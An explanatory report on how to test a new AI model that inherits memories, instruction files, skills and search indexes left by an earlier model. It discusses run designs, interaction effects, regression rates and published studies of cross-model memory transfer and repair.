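# Testing new AI models on the memory and skills left by earlier ones

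## What stays in place when the model is replaced

Inherited state is everything an AI product stores outside its model's weights that an earlier model wrote or used and that a new model can read after an upgrade. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a language model turns its input into output. An upgrade replaces them and usually leaves the rest in place. Inherited state includes notes about the user, standing instructions for a project, saved procedures, old conversations and the indexes that make them searchable.

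When a product switches to a new model, it often keeps the notes left by earlier ones. According to *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, its help page for Claude users, Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. What a product has stored about a person or a project can be much older than that. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) describes memory and models as having different lifetimes. Memory may build up over months or years, rebuilding it for each new model can be costly, and the conversations behind it may no longer exist.

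Goyal and Ray also supply two useful terms. The writer is the model that turns past work into saved memory, and the reader is the model that later uses it. A store is one saved body of memory, instructions or skills, belonging for example to one user or one project. As long as a product runs on a single model, that model is writer and reader at once. On the day of an upgrade the roles come apart: the old model remains the writer of whatever notes it left, and the new one becomes their reader. (The new model then starts adding notes of its own, so before long the store has two writers.)

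An invented case will help. A small firm has used a coding agent on its online shop for a year. An agent, here, is a model that can run commands and edit files as well as talk. The project holds three things:

- A user memory, which the old model wrote. The lead developer likes short answers and looks after the payments code herself.
- An instruction file with a workaround. The old model kept losing track of its own changes, so a developer added a rule: edit one file at a time, and run all the tests after each edit.
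- A deployment skill, which the old model wrote after its first successful release. It lists the steps for putting a new version of the shop online, and one of its commands skips a confirmation prompt on which earlier attempts had hung.

The firm now switches to a new model, and nobody touches the three items.

### What products store, and how the model gets it

User memory is the set of facts and preferences about a person that a product keeps between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, part of ChatGPT's user memory consists of saved memories, which are details that the user asks it to keep or that it saves on its own. OpenAI stores these separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, and its newer memory system continually updates a broad summary of what it has gathered. ChatGPT searches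 past chats only when they seem likely to help with a reply.

The Claude app saves memory as individual topics during a conversation and gives each project a separate memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files that the user can open, correct or delete. Users can also import memories from another company's assistant, so a model other than Claude may have written some or all of a user's stored memories.

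Coding agents keep similar notes, often on the developer's own machine. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, calls them auto memory and lists four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, the state of ongoing work, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. Each project has its own folder with an index file. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation. It loads the detailed notes only when the model opens them.

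Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes memories in the background once a session has been idle for long enough, and adds them to later sessions. The feature is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a developer can choose one model to extract notes from each session and another to merge them. The model that wrote the notes may therefore be different from the model that did the work, which Goyal and Ray call the actor.

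An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a text file of standing directions that the agent reads when it works on a project. It usually sits in the project's code repository, where the whole team shares it. People write most of these files, though Claude Code has a command that drafts a first version from the code. According to OpenAI's *Customization*, a guide to Codex, a developer who corrects the agent should also tell it to update the file "so future sessions inherit the fix". Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. A file that grows this way is partly a record of what a particular model got wrong. The one-file-at-a-time rule in the example is such an entry, and its wording doesn't show which model it was for.

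The main project file loads in full at the start of each session, whatever the task. Claude Code passes it to the model as a message after the system prompt (the developer's opening instructions). Anthropic describes these files as context rather than enforced configuration, meaning that the model tries to follow them but is not guaranteed to.

A skill is a saved procedure, in text or code, that an agent loads when a task requires it, and a skill library is a collection of skills. In Claude Code and Codex, a skill is a folder that contains a text file called SKILL.md and may also contain scripts. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex starts a session by showing the model only each skill's name, description and location, in a list limited to roughly 2% of the text the model can take in at once. Codex then loads a skill's full instructions when the model picks the skill or the user calls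 it by name.

Models write skills as well as use them. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a command that has Claude get an application running from a clean environment, note the commands and settings that worked, and save them in the repository as a skill. Any other agent working there then follows the recipe "instead of rediscovering it". The same guide contains a sample deployment skill with three steps (run the tests, build, push to the server) and a setting that stops the model from starting it unprompted. If the invented firm's deployment skill has that setting, the new model will not read the old one's procedure until someone types the command, which may be weeks after it starts work on the project.

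Raw conversation history differs from all of this because it contains what the user and the model typed, and no model has condensed it. When a Claude user asks about an earlier chat, the app searches the old conversations and puts the matching passages into the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. A transcript preserves details that a note may omit. In an example from *MIGRO* (2026), a paper on a memory system designed to serve one model after another, a user gives a project's budget as 17, later changes it to 18 and then to 19, with a different model in service each time. If the memory retains only 19, a model can use it to answer a question about the latest budget but not about the first.

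The paper states as a general proposition that if two different histories leave exactly the same memory, and a question has different answers in the two, then no reader with only the question and the memory can be sure of answering correctly in both cases. A more capable model does not help, since the information is gone before it starts reading. Claude Code currently deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, and in the Claude app, memory entries from a conversation remain after the conversation expires. A new model may therefore inherit an old model's conclusions without the evidence for them.

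Search indexes are the least visible part of inherited state. A separate model, the embedder, turns each stored passage into a list of numbers (a vector), and a search compares the question's vector with those of the passages. Goyal and Ray point out that the chat model receives only the text that the search returns, not the vectors. It can therefore be replaced without rebuilding the index. A new embedder requires a new index, because its vectors can't be meaningfully compared with the old ones, even when they have the same length. If the old index is kept, the search still returns results and no error message appears. A company that changes its chat model and its embedder in the same release has changed two things that affect what the agent can recall.

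Some products limit how long stored memories last. GitHub (2026) launched memory for its Copilot coding assistant with a 28-day expiry, and Copilot checks each memory against the current code before using it. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* states that unused facts and preferences are automatically deleted after 28 days, so a fact in regular use could still be there when the model changes. Claude Code's memory files have no expiry date and stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them.

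### What happens on the day of an upgrade

OpenAI and Anthropic both present the carry-over as a benefit. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that their earlier conversations "can carry over to newer models", along with any background they have shared about their interests, preferences or goals. Anthropic recommends turning on memory and chat search so that a new model can adapt to the user straight away. It also suggests asking Claude to review the conversations the user liked most and write itself instructions based on them. A user who follows that advice is asking the new model to copy the old one's manner, and the instructions may still be in place when the new model is itself replaced.

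The model can be switched without the user doing anything. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and the GPT-5.1 models a month later. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations and projects moved by default to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models, as did custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. Instructions that someone may have spent weeks adjusting to suit GPT-4o now guide a different model.

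Neither company's advice on model changes includes a step for checking the old material against the new model. The closest thing is an audit command in Claude Code, which has Claude check instruction files and skills for outdated or conflicting content, including "instructions written for older models". The command produces a report with proposed edits and changes nothing until the user agrees. Someone has to think to run it, and by default it does not cover the notes in auto memory. In the example, it might well catch the one-file-at-a-time rule if Claude can tell from the text that the rule was a workaround and not a house style.

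Memory stores can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic recently moved users of the Claude app from one memory system to another. The old system rewrote a summary of a person's chats every 24 hours, and the new one saves topics as they come up. Users who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move could export their old memory until September 9, 2026, and paste the missing part back in. A tester who compared Claude's behaviour before and after such a move could easily mistake a change in its notes for a change in the model.

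### How a store differs from weights

What a model learns in training is spread across its weights, where people can't read it directly, and a replacement with different weights does not automatically receive it. A store of memories and skills is mostly text or code. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skill libraries, shows that a skill's portability depends on its format. Some research systems hold a skill as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with a compatible base model. Skills in plain language are portable across models, and so are skills in code, as long as the new model can call the same software. People can read and edit both without retraining anything.

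A tester can copy a store, freeze it, delete a line and run the model again to see what changes, which nobody can do as neatly with a fact in the weights. But a developer has one set of weights to test for a given model and as many stores as it has users and projects, and some of those stores sit on other people's machines. The stores also keep changing. Li treats a library as part of the agent's state, with the library at one moment, L<sub>t</sub>, becoming L<sub>t+1</sub> as the agent adds, revises or removes skills, so a test on L<sub>t</sub> covers only that version of the library.

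A cold start means testing a model with an empty store, and a warm start means testing it with a store already filled. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a warm start in which an agent attempts ten practice tasks before deployment, an expert marks each attempt right or wrong, and the agent writes the lessons into a playbook that it uses in its real work. An expert has therefore graded every attempt behind that playbook, but a store inherited from an older model after a year of ordinary use will seldom have had such a check. Both kinds of start occur on launch day. A new customer uses the model with an empty store, while the firm with the online shop uses it with a store that another model wrote.

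That leaves three questions. The first is what the new model does with the material. It might follow the one-file-at-a-time rule and work more slowly than it needs to, ignore the rule, or run the deployment skill as written and skip a confirmation prompt that it could have handled. The second is whether the developer must test the model on such material before release. The answer matters most for an inability argument, the argument that a system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing in question. If testing is required, the third question is how to do it, including whose stores the testers should use, from what date, and what they should compare the result with.

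## How to tell the effect of a new model from the effect of what it inherits

Suppose the online shop's coding agent completes 55 of 100 test tasks before the upgrade and 80 of the same 100 after it. The new model may be better at this work whatever notes it has, or it may get more out of the old model's notes than the old model did. A tester can't tell which from the two totals, because the agent had those notes in both runs. To separate the two effects, the tester has to run both models with and without the old model's notes, and then run the new model again with notes of its own.

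### Five runs instead of two

The success rates in this table are invented. All five runs use the same tasks, tools and time limits.

| Model | Store | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Empty | 40% |
| Old | Its own | 55% |
| New | Empty | 60% |
| New | Inherited from the old model | 80% |
| New | Its own | 70% |

A new customer, who starts with an empty store, gains 20 points from the upgrade (40 to 60). The firm, which keeps its old store, gains 25 (55 to 80). The store itself adds 15 points for the old model (40 to 55) and 20 for the new one (60 to 80).

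Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, distinguishes two tests. Switching a component on and off shows whether it is worth having. Swapping one component for another shows which is better, but not whether either is better than having none. The firm's score rose from 55 to 80 when it swapped models. That rise alone is not evidence that the notes help, since the new model might have scored 80 without them.

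The new model scores 70 with its own store and 80 with the inherited one. Because the same model reads both, the 10-point difference must come from the stores. Goyal and Ray rely on this comparison because it separates losses in the handover from the new model's general ability. The firm can also use the scores to decide what to do with the old notes. It starts at 55, and would reach 60 by deleting them, 70 by having the new model write fresh ones, and 80 by keeping them.

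What a 10-point gap means depends on how the new model got its own store. Goyal and Ray gave both of their models the same history to summarise, so the stores differed only in how they were written. If the new model instead does an afternoon of practice tasks and takes notes on them, which is also a reasonable test, its store reflects different and much shorter experience than the old model's year at the shop, as well as different writing.

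### What a missing run costs

If a developer has only the two empty-store scores, it knows what the upgrade does for new customers and nothing about existing ones. Other gaps do less obvious damage:

- Without the old model's empty-store score, nobody can tell whether the store became more or less useful after the upgrade.
- Without the old model's score with its store, there is no "before" figure for existing users.
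- Without the new model's empty-store score, all of the 80 could be the model's own doing.
- Without the new model's score on its own store, a tester can't tell whether the old notes are especially good or whether any notes would have helped.

The old model's two runs also have to be done before its vendor retires it. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that customers lose access to a model once it is retired.

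The costliest omission is the run with the inherited store. Suppose the score measures a dangerous capability, and the developer has decided that anything above 75 calls for extra safeguards. The new model scores 60 with an empty store and 70 with its own, so a developer that ran only those two tests would report that the model stays below the threshold. With the inherited store it scores 80. (The controlled evidence on stores and readers comes mostly from ordinary tasks, so applying the pattern to dangerous capabilities is an inference.)

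### Interaction

Could the developer have worked out the 80 without running it? The obvious method is to add the parts. The old model scores 40 with nothing, the new model adds 20 and the store adds 15, which makes 75. That sum lands exactly on the threshold and is 5 points too low. The missing 5 points are the interaction, the amount by which the value of the store changes when the model changes:

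interaction = (80 − 60) − (55 − 40) = +5

The interaction is also 5 when calculated as the value of the upgrade with the store minus its value without the store (25 − 20). If the interaction were zero, the store would have the same value for both models, and only then would the separate effects of the upgrade and the store add up to their combined effect.

Interactions can also be negative. If the one-file-at-a-time rule and similar notes raised the old model's score by 15 points but lowered the new model's by 5, the new model would score 55 with the inherited store, and the interaction would be −20. The firm would then see 55 both before and after the upgrade, and might reasonably conclude that the new model was no better. Only the empty-store runs would show the 20-point improvement that the old notes cancelled out.

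*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) contains an example of the same arithmetic, with two learning channels in place of a model and a store. The experiment tested every combination of "fact return" and "skill return" switched on or off. There were 379 successes out of 600 with both on, 343 with only skill return, 362 with only fact return and 358 with neither. Skill return therefore lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points when fact return was off, and would have been rejected if tested only by itself, but it raised the rate by 2.83 points when fact return was on. The interaction between the two was about 5.33 points.

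*IFCMemoryBench* (2026) tests agents that look up information about buildings. One of its experiments comes closer to an upgrade because it changes only the model that reads the memory. Both models answered the same 143 tasks from the same stored material. Of the three memory systems, a plain file memory performed best with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while a system called Mem0 performed best with Grok. A developer that chose its memory system to suit the old model may therefore have the wrong one for the new model.

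The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, a benchmark that has published its design and has its runs still in progress, plan to report a normalised gain next to the plain one. It divides the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with the skill − score without) / (100 − score without)

In the invented example, the store recovers 15 of the old model's 60 missing points, or 25%, and 20 of the new model's 40, or 50%. The interaction is only 5 points in plain scores, but on this scale the store's effect doubles. The choice of scale matters more with strong models, because a model that scores 95 with an empty store can gain at most 5 points from anything. If a store gave the old model 15 points, the interaction will be −10 or lower, even if the notes are excellent.

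### Skill gain and retained performance

Two summary measures recur in this literature. The simpler one is skill gain:

skill gain = score with the skill − score without it

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's scores with and without a skill on the same held-out tasks, which played no part in writing the skill. They split each set of tasks in half. A model attempted one half, and another model, or sometimes the same one, turned those attempts into a skill. The model that had made the attempts then did the other half with and without the skill. Without this split, the skill might simply contain the answers. In a quarter of their pairings, the skill lowered the score, which is called negative transfer.

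A tester should compute the gain from a skill over all the tasks, including those on which the model never opened it. Comparing only the runs that used the skill can be badly misleading, as Zhang shows with a coin-toss example. A model succeeds half the time with or without a useless skill, but happens to open the skill in exactly the runs that succeed. Those runs have a success rate of 100%, while matching runs without the skill have 50%, so the useless skill appears to add 50 points. Real cases will be less extreme, but a model may well consult its notes more often when a task is going badly, or when it is going well. Restricting the comparison also misses some real effects, since listing a skill's name and description can change what a model does even if the model never opens the skill.

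Skill gain measures the effect of the whole package, including the extra text the model reads and the extra steps it takes. Zhang discusses a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from added memory often vanished once the plain agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed view of each page. The original gain is still real for someone deciding whether to deploy the package, but a tester who wants to claim that the notes hold something the new model lacks should also try the empty-store run with a bigger budget.

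The other measure is Goyal and Ray's Retained Performance After Swap, or RPAS. It compares an inherited store with the reader's own:

RPAS = (inherited-store score − chance) / (own-store score − chance)

Chance is the score expected from guessing. If that score is zero on the shop's tasks, RPAS is 80/70, or about 1.14. A value of 1 means the new model does as well with the old notes as with its own, and a higher value means it does better with the old notes.

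The ratio becomes erratic when the own-store score is close to chance. On four-option questions, guessing earns 25%. If the new model scores 27 with its own store and 29 with the inherited one, RPAS is 4/2, or 2, which makes the old notes look twice as good even though the scores differ by only two points. If the own-store score is 26 on a second attempt, RPAS becomes 4, and if it is 24, RPAS becomes −4. Goyal and Ray therefore use the ratio only when the own-store score is at least 20 points above chance, and they also report the plain difference.

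RPAS also leaves out the new model's score with an empty store. If the model scored 90 with an empty store, 70 with its own and 80 with the inherited one, RPAS would still be 1.14, although both stores made it worse. Goyal and Ray designed their experiment to avoid this problem by using random codes as answers. A model could learn these only from memory, so with an empty store it could only guess. On coding tasks, a model can do much of the work without notes, so its empty-store score can be well above chance. Subtracting that score instead of chance shows how much each store adds. If the empty-store score were 60 rather than 90, the ratio would be (80 − 60)/(70 − 60) = 2, meaning that the inherited store adds twice as much as the new model's own.

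### Tasks that the upgrade breaks

A negative flip is an item that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers, which is the share of tested items that are negative flips. They compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences are negative flips, then replacing one network with the other introduces errors on about one image in twenty, even though overall accuracy stays the same. Negative flips also occurred when the new network was far more accurate. Moving from AlexNet, a much older design, to ResNet-152 produced them on 3% of images.

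The idea was later applied to language models, and Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended it to tasks such as summarising, which have no single right answer. They also argue that a change from one wrong answer to another can matter, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake. The shop's one-file-at-a-time rule is a workaround of this kind that somebody wrote down.

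For the firm, the rise from 55 to 80 could break down like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 49 | 6 | 55 |
| Old model wrong | 31 | 14 | 45 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The upgrade fixes 31 tasks and breaks 6, which gives the 25-point rise. The totals alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 20. If the six broken tasks include putting the shop online, the developer will not feel that the agent has improved. Published negative flip rates may not be comparable, because papers use different denominators. Yan and colleagues would report 6% here, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items the old model got right, which gives 6/55, or about 11%.

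The table doesn't show whether the model or the store caused the six tasks to fail, so the tester has to check the same tasks in the new model's run with an empty store. If the model completes four of them there, the old notes probably caused those four failures, and the other two tasks are probably too hard for the new model even without the notes.

Some flips will occur with no store at all. Xu and Wu put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, as separate single-turn requests in which only the model's name changed. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its rate of correct answers fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on a set of hard mathematics problems but was reliably worse on 6% of them. On a test of following instructions, it scored 1.9 points higher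 but was reliably worse on 8.3% of items.

Xu and Wu also found that some losses were due to formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 when the marking forgave small formatting differences. The number of regressions can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged how well documents answered search queries, and one of two standard prompts produced far more regressions than the other across nearly all the model families. An inherited instruction file is also a prompt that stays the same while the model changes, so it could plausibly raise or lower the number of flips.

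If each task is run only once, some flips will happen by chance. Zhang gives the example of a task on which both systems succeed half the time. In independent runs, the old system will succeed and the new one fail a quarter of the time, even though nothing has become worse. So six observed flips may not be six damaged tasks, and the tester has to rerun those tasks to find out.

For a dangerous capability, I expect the most interesting results to be the 31 tasks that the old system failed and the new one can do.

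### When the tools change with the model

A new model is often released with a new version of its harness, the program that runs the model's tools and decides what text it receives. Everything so far assumes that the harness stays the same and only the model and the store vary. Dong and colleagues observe that most existing evidence comes from testing each model in its own vendor's harness or several models in just one harness. A difference between two systems may then come from the model, the harness or the combination. They therefore run every model in each of four harnesses, with the same permitted tools for a given task, and compare models only within the same harness.

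Retrieval is the part most likely to cause confusion. When Goyal and Ray replaced only the embedder and rebuilt the index, accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the same chat models and the same histories. A firm that changed its embedder and chat model at the same time could easily credit such a gain to the chat model. Changing one at a time during testing avoids this mistake, even if the product will ship both changes together.

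Huang and colleagues removed retrieval by placing a single skill in the model's system prompt. This isolates the effect of the skill's content, but it skips a step the shop's agent has to perform: noticing that the deployment skill exists and choosing to open it. Dong and colleagues plan to test both conditions, with a person picking the right skill in one and the agent searching an installed library in the other. They will also record which skills the agent loaded. Without that record, a low score with an inherited library could mean either that the skills are bad or that the new model never opened them.

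### When the store changes during the test

An agent that takes notes will also take them during a test, so the new model's "empty" store is empty only for the first task. As notes accumulate, its score will drift from 60 towards the 70 it gets with a store of its own. If the average comes out at 66, the inherited store will appear to add 14 points when it actually adds 20. The inherited store also changes during the test, as the new model corrects the old notes or adds to them.

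Dong and colleagues point out that a second attempt at a task isn't independent if the agent can read what it learned from the first. In their memory-off condition, each run gets a new session, a new working folder and a fresh area for memory, and nothing it produces reaches a later run. Leaks can be hard to spot. An early version of Goyal and Ray's own software reused saved answers instead of rerunning a test, so the repeats would have agreed with each other whatever the model did.

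With a filled store, the equivalent precaution is to restore the same frozen copy before every task. All five runs then measure what they are meant to, but they leave out whatever the agent would have learned along the way. A tester who wants to include that learning can let the store grow, but should do so in a separate experiment, with the same tasks in the same order for each model. This measures the effect of starting with the old notes, including everything the new model later builds on them, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of the notes themselves.

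## Whether a new model can use the memory an older model wrote

Goyal and Ray provide the fullest measurements of how well one model can use another's memory. They had two models write memories of the same events, then had each model answer questions using each set of memories.

The events come from 48 histories generated by a script, each with 160 questions. Neutral roles and random codes replace real names and values. Some questions ask for a plain fact, while others depend on a value that changed, contradictory statements, a chain of relations or recognising an alias. A program, rather than a model, marks each answer by checking the code in it. The two models tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, are small and similar in size.

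Goyal and Ray stored each history in four formats:

- Raw history keeps the complete transcript, and the reader goes through all of it for every question.
- Retrieval cuts the transcript into chunks, and a search passes the eight best matches to the reader.
- Notes are a model's own summary in ordinary language, up to 128 kibibytes long.
- A fixed-schema graph holds each fact in a set form, such as "project A, deadline, value". The researchers fixed the form and the names of the relations in advance, and the model fills in the values.

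No model writes the first two formats, so they serve as controls.

### Results by direction

| Format | Reader | Own store | Inherited store | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 |
| Graph | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.1 |
| Graph | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0 |

The scores depend mostly on which model wrote the notes. Both models score about 47% with Qwen's notes, but with Llama's notes, Llama scores 37.6% and Qwen 33.9%. Qwen therefore does much worse with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama does much better with Qwen's.

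Qwen wrote better notes than Llama. In a calibration run with a slightly higher size limit, Qwen's notes took up about 143 kibibytes and kept 85.6% of the passages needed to answer the questions. Llama's took up 159 kibibytes and kept 64.5%.

Moving from Llama to Qwen looks more like an upgrade than the reverse, since Qwen answered about 91% of the questions correctly when given the raw history and Llama answered 71%. Yet a user who made that move and kept the old notes would have seen accuracy fall from 37.6% to 33.9%. The old notes were still far better than an empty store, because without any notes Qwen would have had to guess.

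The two writer models produced nearly interchangeable graphs because the schema left them little freedom in what to record or how. But Goyal and Ray derived the schema from the event fields in their own scripts, so it fitted the material perfectly. The online shop's notes on why a deployment failed would not fit a schema so neatly. The reader models also queried the graph and the notes in different ways, so the comparison between the two is partly a comparison of reading methods.

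### Why two of the four predictions failed

Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions and the rule that each needed an effect significantly greater than five points to be confirmed. Two concerned the notes. The first was that changing the writer would lower the notes' retained performance (the RPAS ratio, as a percentage) by more than five points, averaged over both directions. The second was that this drop would be more than five points larger than the graph's.

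The data supported neither. The estimates were −1.47 and −1.51 points, where a negative number means inherited notes did slightly better. Relative to the readers' scores with their own stores, Llama's gain is about 26% and Qwen's loss is about 28%, so the two nearly cancel when averaged.

The average measures how much accuracy a model loses by reading notes that another model wrote. Each writer's notes count once as a reader's own and once as inherited, so the difference in quality between the writers cancels out. The remaining loss is only 1.7 points in plain accuracy. I read this as evidence that notes are not closely tied to the model that wrote them, at least for facts of this kind. The average is less useful for planning an upgrade, because a firm that upgrades moves in one direction only and will see either the loss of 13.3 points or the gain of 9.9.

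The other two predictions, about search indexes and repair, held up. Goyal and Ray describe their recorded plan as an internal safeguard, not a full preregistration. They ran the planned statistical method only after trying a simpler one, but both methods led to the same four verdicts.

### Where the information goes missing

A wrong answer can have several causes. The writer may have left the fact out, the search may have missed it, or the reader may have had it and still answered wrongly. To separate these causes, Goyal and Ray asked the questions under two further conditions. In one, they handed the reader the exact stored items that should contain the answer. In the other, they handed it the original event. With accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, the losses are:

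retrieval loss = accuracy with the right stored items − normal accuracy

writing loss = accuracy with the original event − accuracy with the right stored items

reading loss = 1 − accuracy with the original event

The three add up to 1 minus normal accuracy, which is the total loss.

| Format | Total loss | Retrieval | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.584 | 0.036 (6%) | 0.467 (80%) | 0.081 (14%) |
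| Retrieval from transcript | 0.450 | 0.364 (81%) | 0.005 (1%) | 0.081 (18%) |

With notes, average accuracy was about 42%. It rose to 45% when the reader was given the right note and to 92% when it was given the original event. Most errors occurred because the fact was missing from the note or damaged in it. When Qwen read Llama's notes, writing the notes accounted for 88.8% of the lost accuracy. With retrieval from the transcript, the chunks contained the facts, but the search found the right evidence only about 60% of the time. It was a basic search, with no second stage to re-rank the results.

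Goyal and Ray also tested whether style was the problem by having each model rewrite the other's notes in its own style. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote the notes and by 4.2 points when Llama did, although Llama rewrote only 42% of the notes it was meant to. Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites.

The decomposition helps diagnose errors but doesn't prove what caused each one. "Reading loss" is whatever loss is left over, including any due to the difficulty of the questions. The table omits the graph because the graph's readers did worse when given isolated facts than when searching it normally, so the test would have been misleading.

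If the same holds for real products, a stronger model will recover little from poor notes. But missing facts about a real project are easier to recover than random codes, because a capable coding agent can often find them in the codebase or work them out.

### A half-migrated search index

A company that changes its embedder needs a new search index, and if it has years of history, it may want to rebuild the index gradually. Goyal and Ray tested what happens when the index is only partly rebuilt, using versions 1.0 and 1.5 of the embedder bge-large-en.

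| Index | Answer accuracy | Gain over old index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Old vectors only | 42.6% | – |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | +4.96 |
| All new | 54.5% | +11.90 |

The half-converted index gave well under half of the improvement. The data supported two predictions, one of which was this shortfall of about seven points. Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the database accepted the mixture without an error. Goyal and Ray recommend building the new index separately and switching only when it is complete. If both indexes must run for a while, the system should keep them apart and direct each search by index version.

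A tester should therefore record the state of the index along with the model's name. If a developer tested for a dangerous capability while half the index was still old, the score could be lower than the product's score a week later. This is an inference from a test on harmless facts, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter.

### Repairing an inherited store

Suppose the old notes turn out to be poor. Goyal and Ray measured what it costs to fix them with a quantity called cost to recover:

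CTR(X) = the cost of the cheapest tested repair that brings the new reader to at least X of its own-store score

The target X is 90%, 95% or 99%, and the cost is infinite if no repair reaches it. The researchers compared two ways of repairing notes at three budget levels. The new model either rewrites the existing notes or writes new ones from the original history.

Rewriting the notes alone did not reach even the 90% target for any of the 48 histories in either direction. When Qwen was the new model, repair from the original history reached that target in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of $0.76 among the successes. It reached the 95% target in 28 cases and the 99% target in 22. When Llama was the new model, it never reached any target, because every attempt hit the output length limit before finishing the notes. A higher limit might have changed that. Averaged over both directions and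 all budgets, repair from the original history beat repair from the notes by 8.9 points, which was the other prediction the data supported.

The repairs with Llama most likely failed because Llama damaged Qwen's notes when rewriting them, which is consistent with its tendency to drop identifiers. In the model swap, Llama had performed better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so the notes were already above the target before the repair. A team that upgrades and immediately has the new model "clean up" the old memory could make things worse in the same way.

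Mechanical repairs were cheap and reliable. Rebuilding the search index met every target in all 48 histories and cost about $0.013 per history. Rebuilding the graph cost almost nothing and nearly always worked.

These results support keeping the original conversations where privacy rules allow. If a product deletes transcripts but keeps the notes, as Claude Code does, later models have to repair the notes without the transcripts, which never succeeded here. Goyal and Ray recommend keeping an encrypted copy with restricted access and a deletion schedule, and testing the actual repair model beforehand.

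### How much testing is enough

To decide how many histories to use, Goyal and Ray first ran 12 separate ones to see how much results varied. They then calculated that they would need 248 for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Scores varied so much because a fault in the set-up had left the notes with only 46% of the necessary evidence. After they fixed the instructions and the size allocation, the number needed fell to 48. They had wanted notes that kept at least 90% of the evidence, but no version did, so they lowered the minimum to 60% and recorded the change.

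Few firms will run 160 questions on each of 48 histories before an upgrade, so Goyal and Ray checked whether the score on 20 fixed questions could predict the score on the other 140. The two scores were fairly closely correlated (0.86), but the predictions were off by an average of 9.5 points for a new history and 10 for a new pair of models. For an unfamiliar memory format, the average error was 12 points, and the predictions tended to be about 3 points too high.

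Much of that error is probably unavoidable with so few questions. Each answer is worth five points, and when the true accuracy is 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 11 points.

Qwen scored 47% with its own notes. If the quick check on an inherited store gives 10%, something is badly wrong even allowing for the check's error, and the team can stop the rollout. If it gives 45%, the store may be fine, or the true score may be 35%, which is 12 points lower than with Qwen's own notes. The team therefore can't approve a rollout on the quick check alone. Goyal and Ray suggest using it to rank options, with a separate calibration for each memory format, and running the full test before approval.

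### Memory built to outlast its writer

Some researchers have tried to design memory that any model can use, by translating what models write, by keeping the originals, or by filtering out advice that suits only one model.

*Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts two small translator models between the main models and the memory store. One rewrites what a model saves, and the other rewrites the saved text for the model about to read it. Each translator receives a profile of the model it serves, with its name, family, rough size and preferred style. Training keeps the translations from the most successful trial runs and gives extra practice with the models that have benefited least so far.

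In one example, the question is which of two films has the younger director. GPT-5.4-mini had noted that one director's birth year was missing and that someone should look it up. The retrieved evidence already contained the year, so the writing translator dropped the instruction and saved both birth years. The reading translator then gave one model a table and another a step-by-step chain of evidence.

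Yang and colleagues had seven commercial models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read one another's notes in every combination. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Without translation, models scored 13.7 points higher with their own notes than with others' on one set of questions and 25.9 points higher on another. Translation eliminated this gap and roughly doubled average scores, from 29.7 to 57.3 on the first set and from 38.8 to 75.1 on the second.

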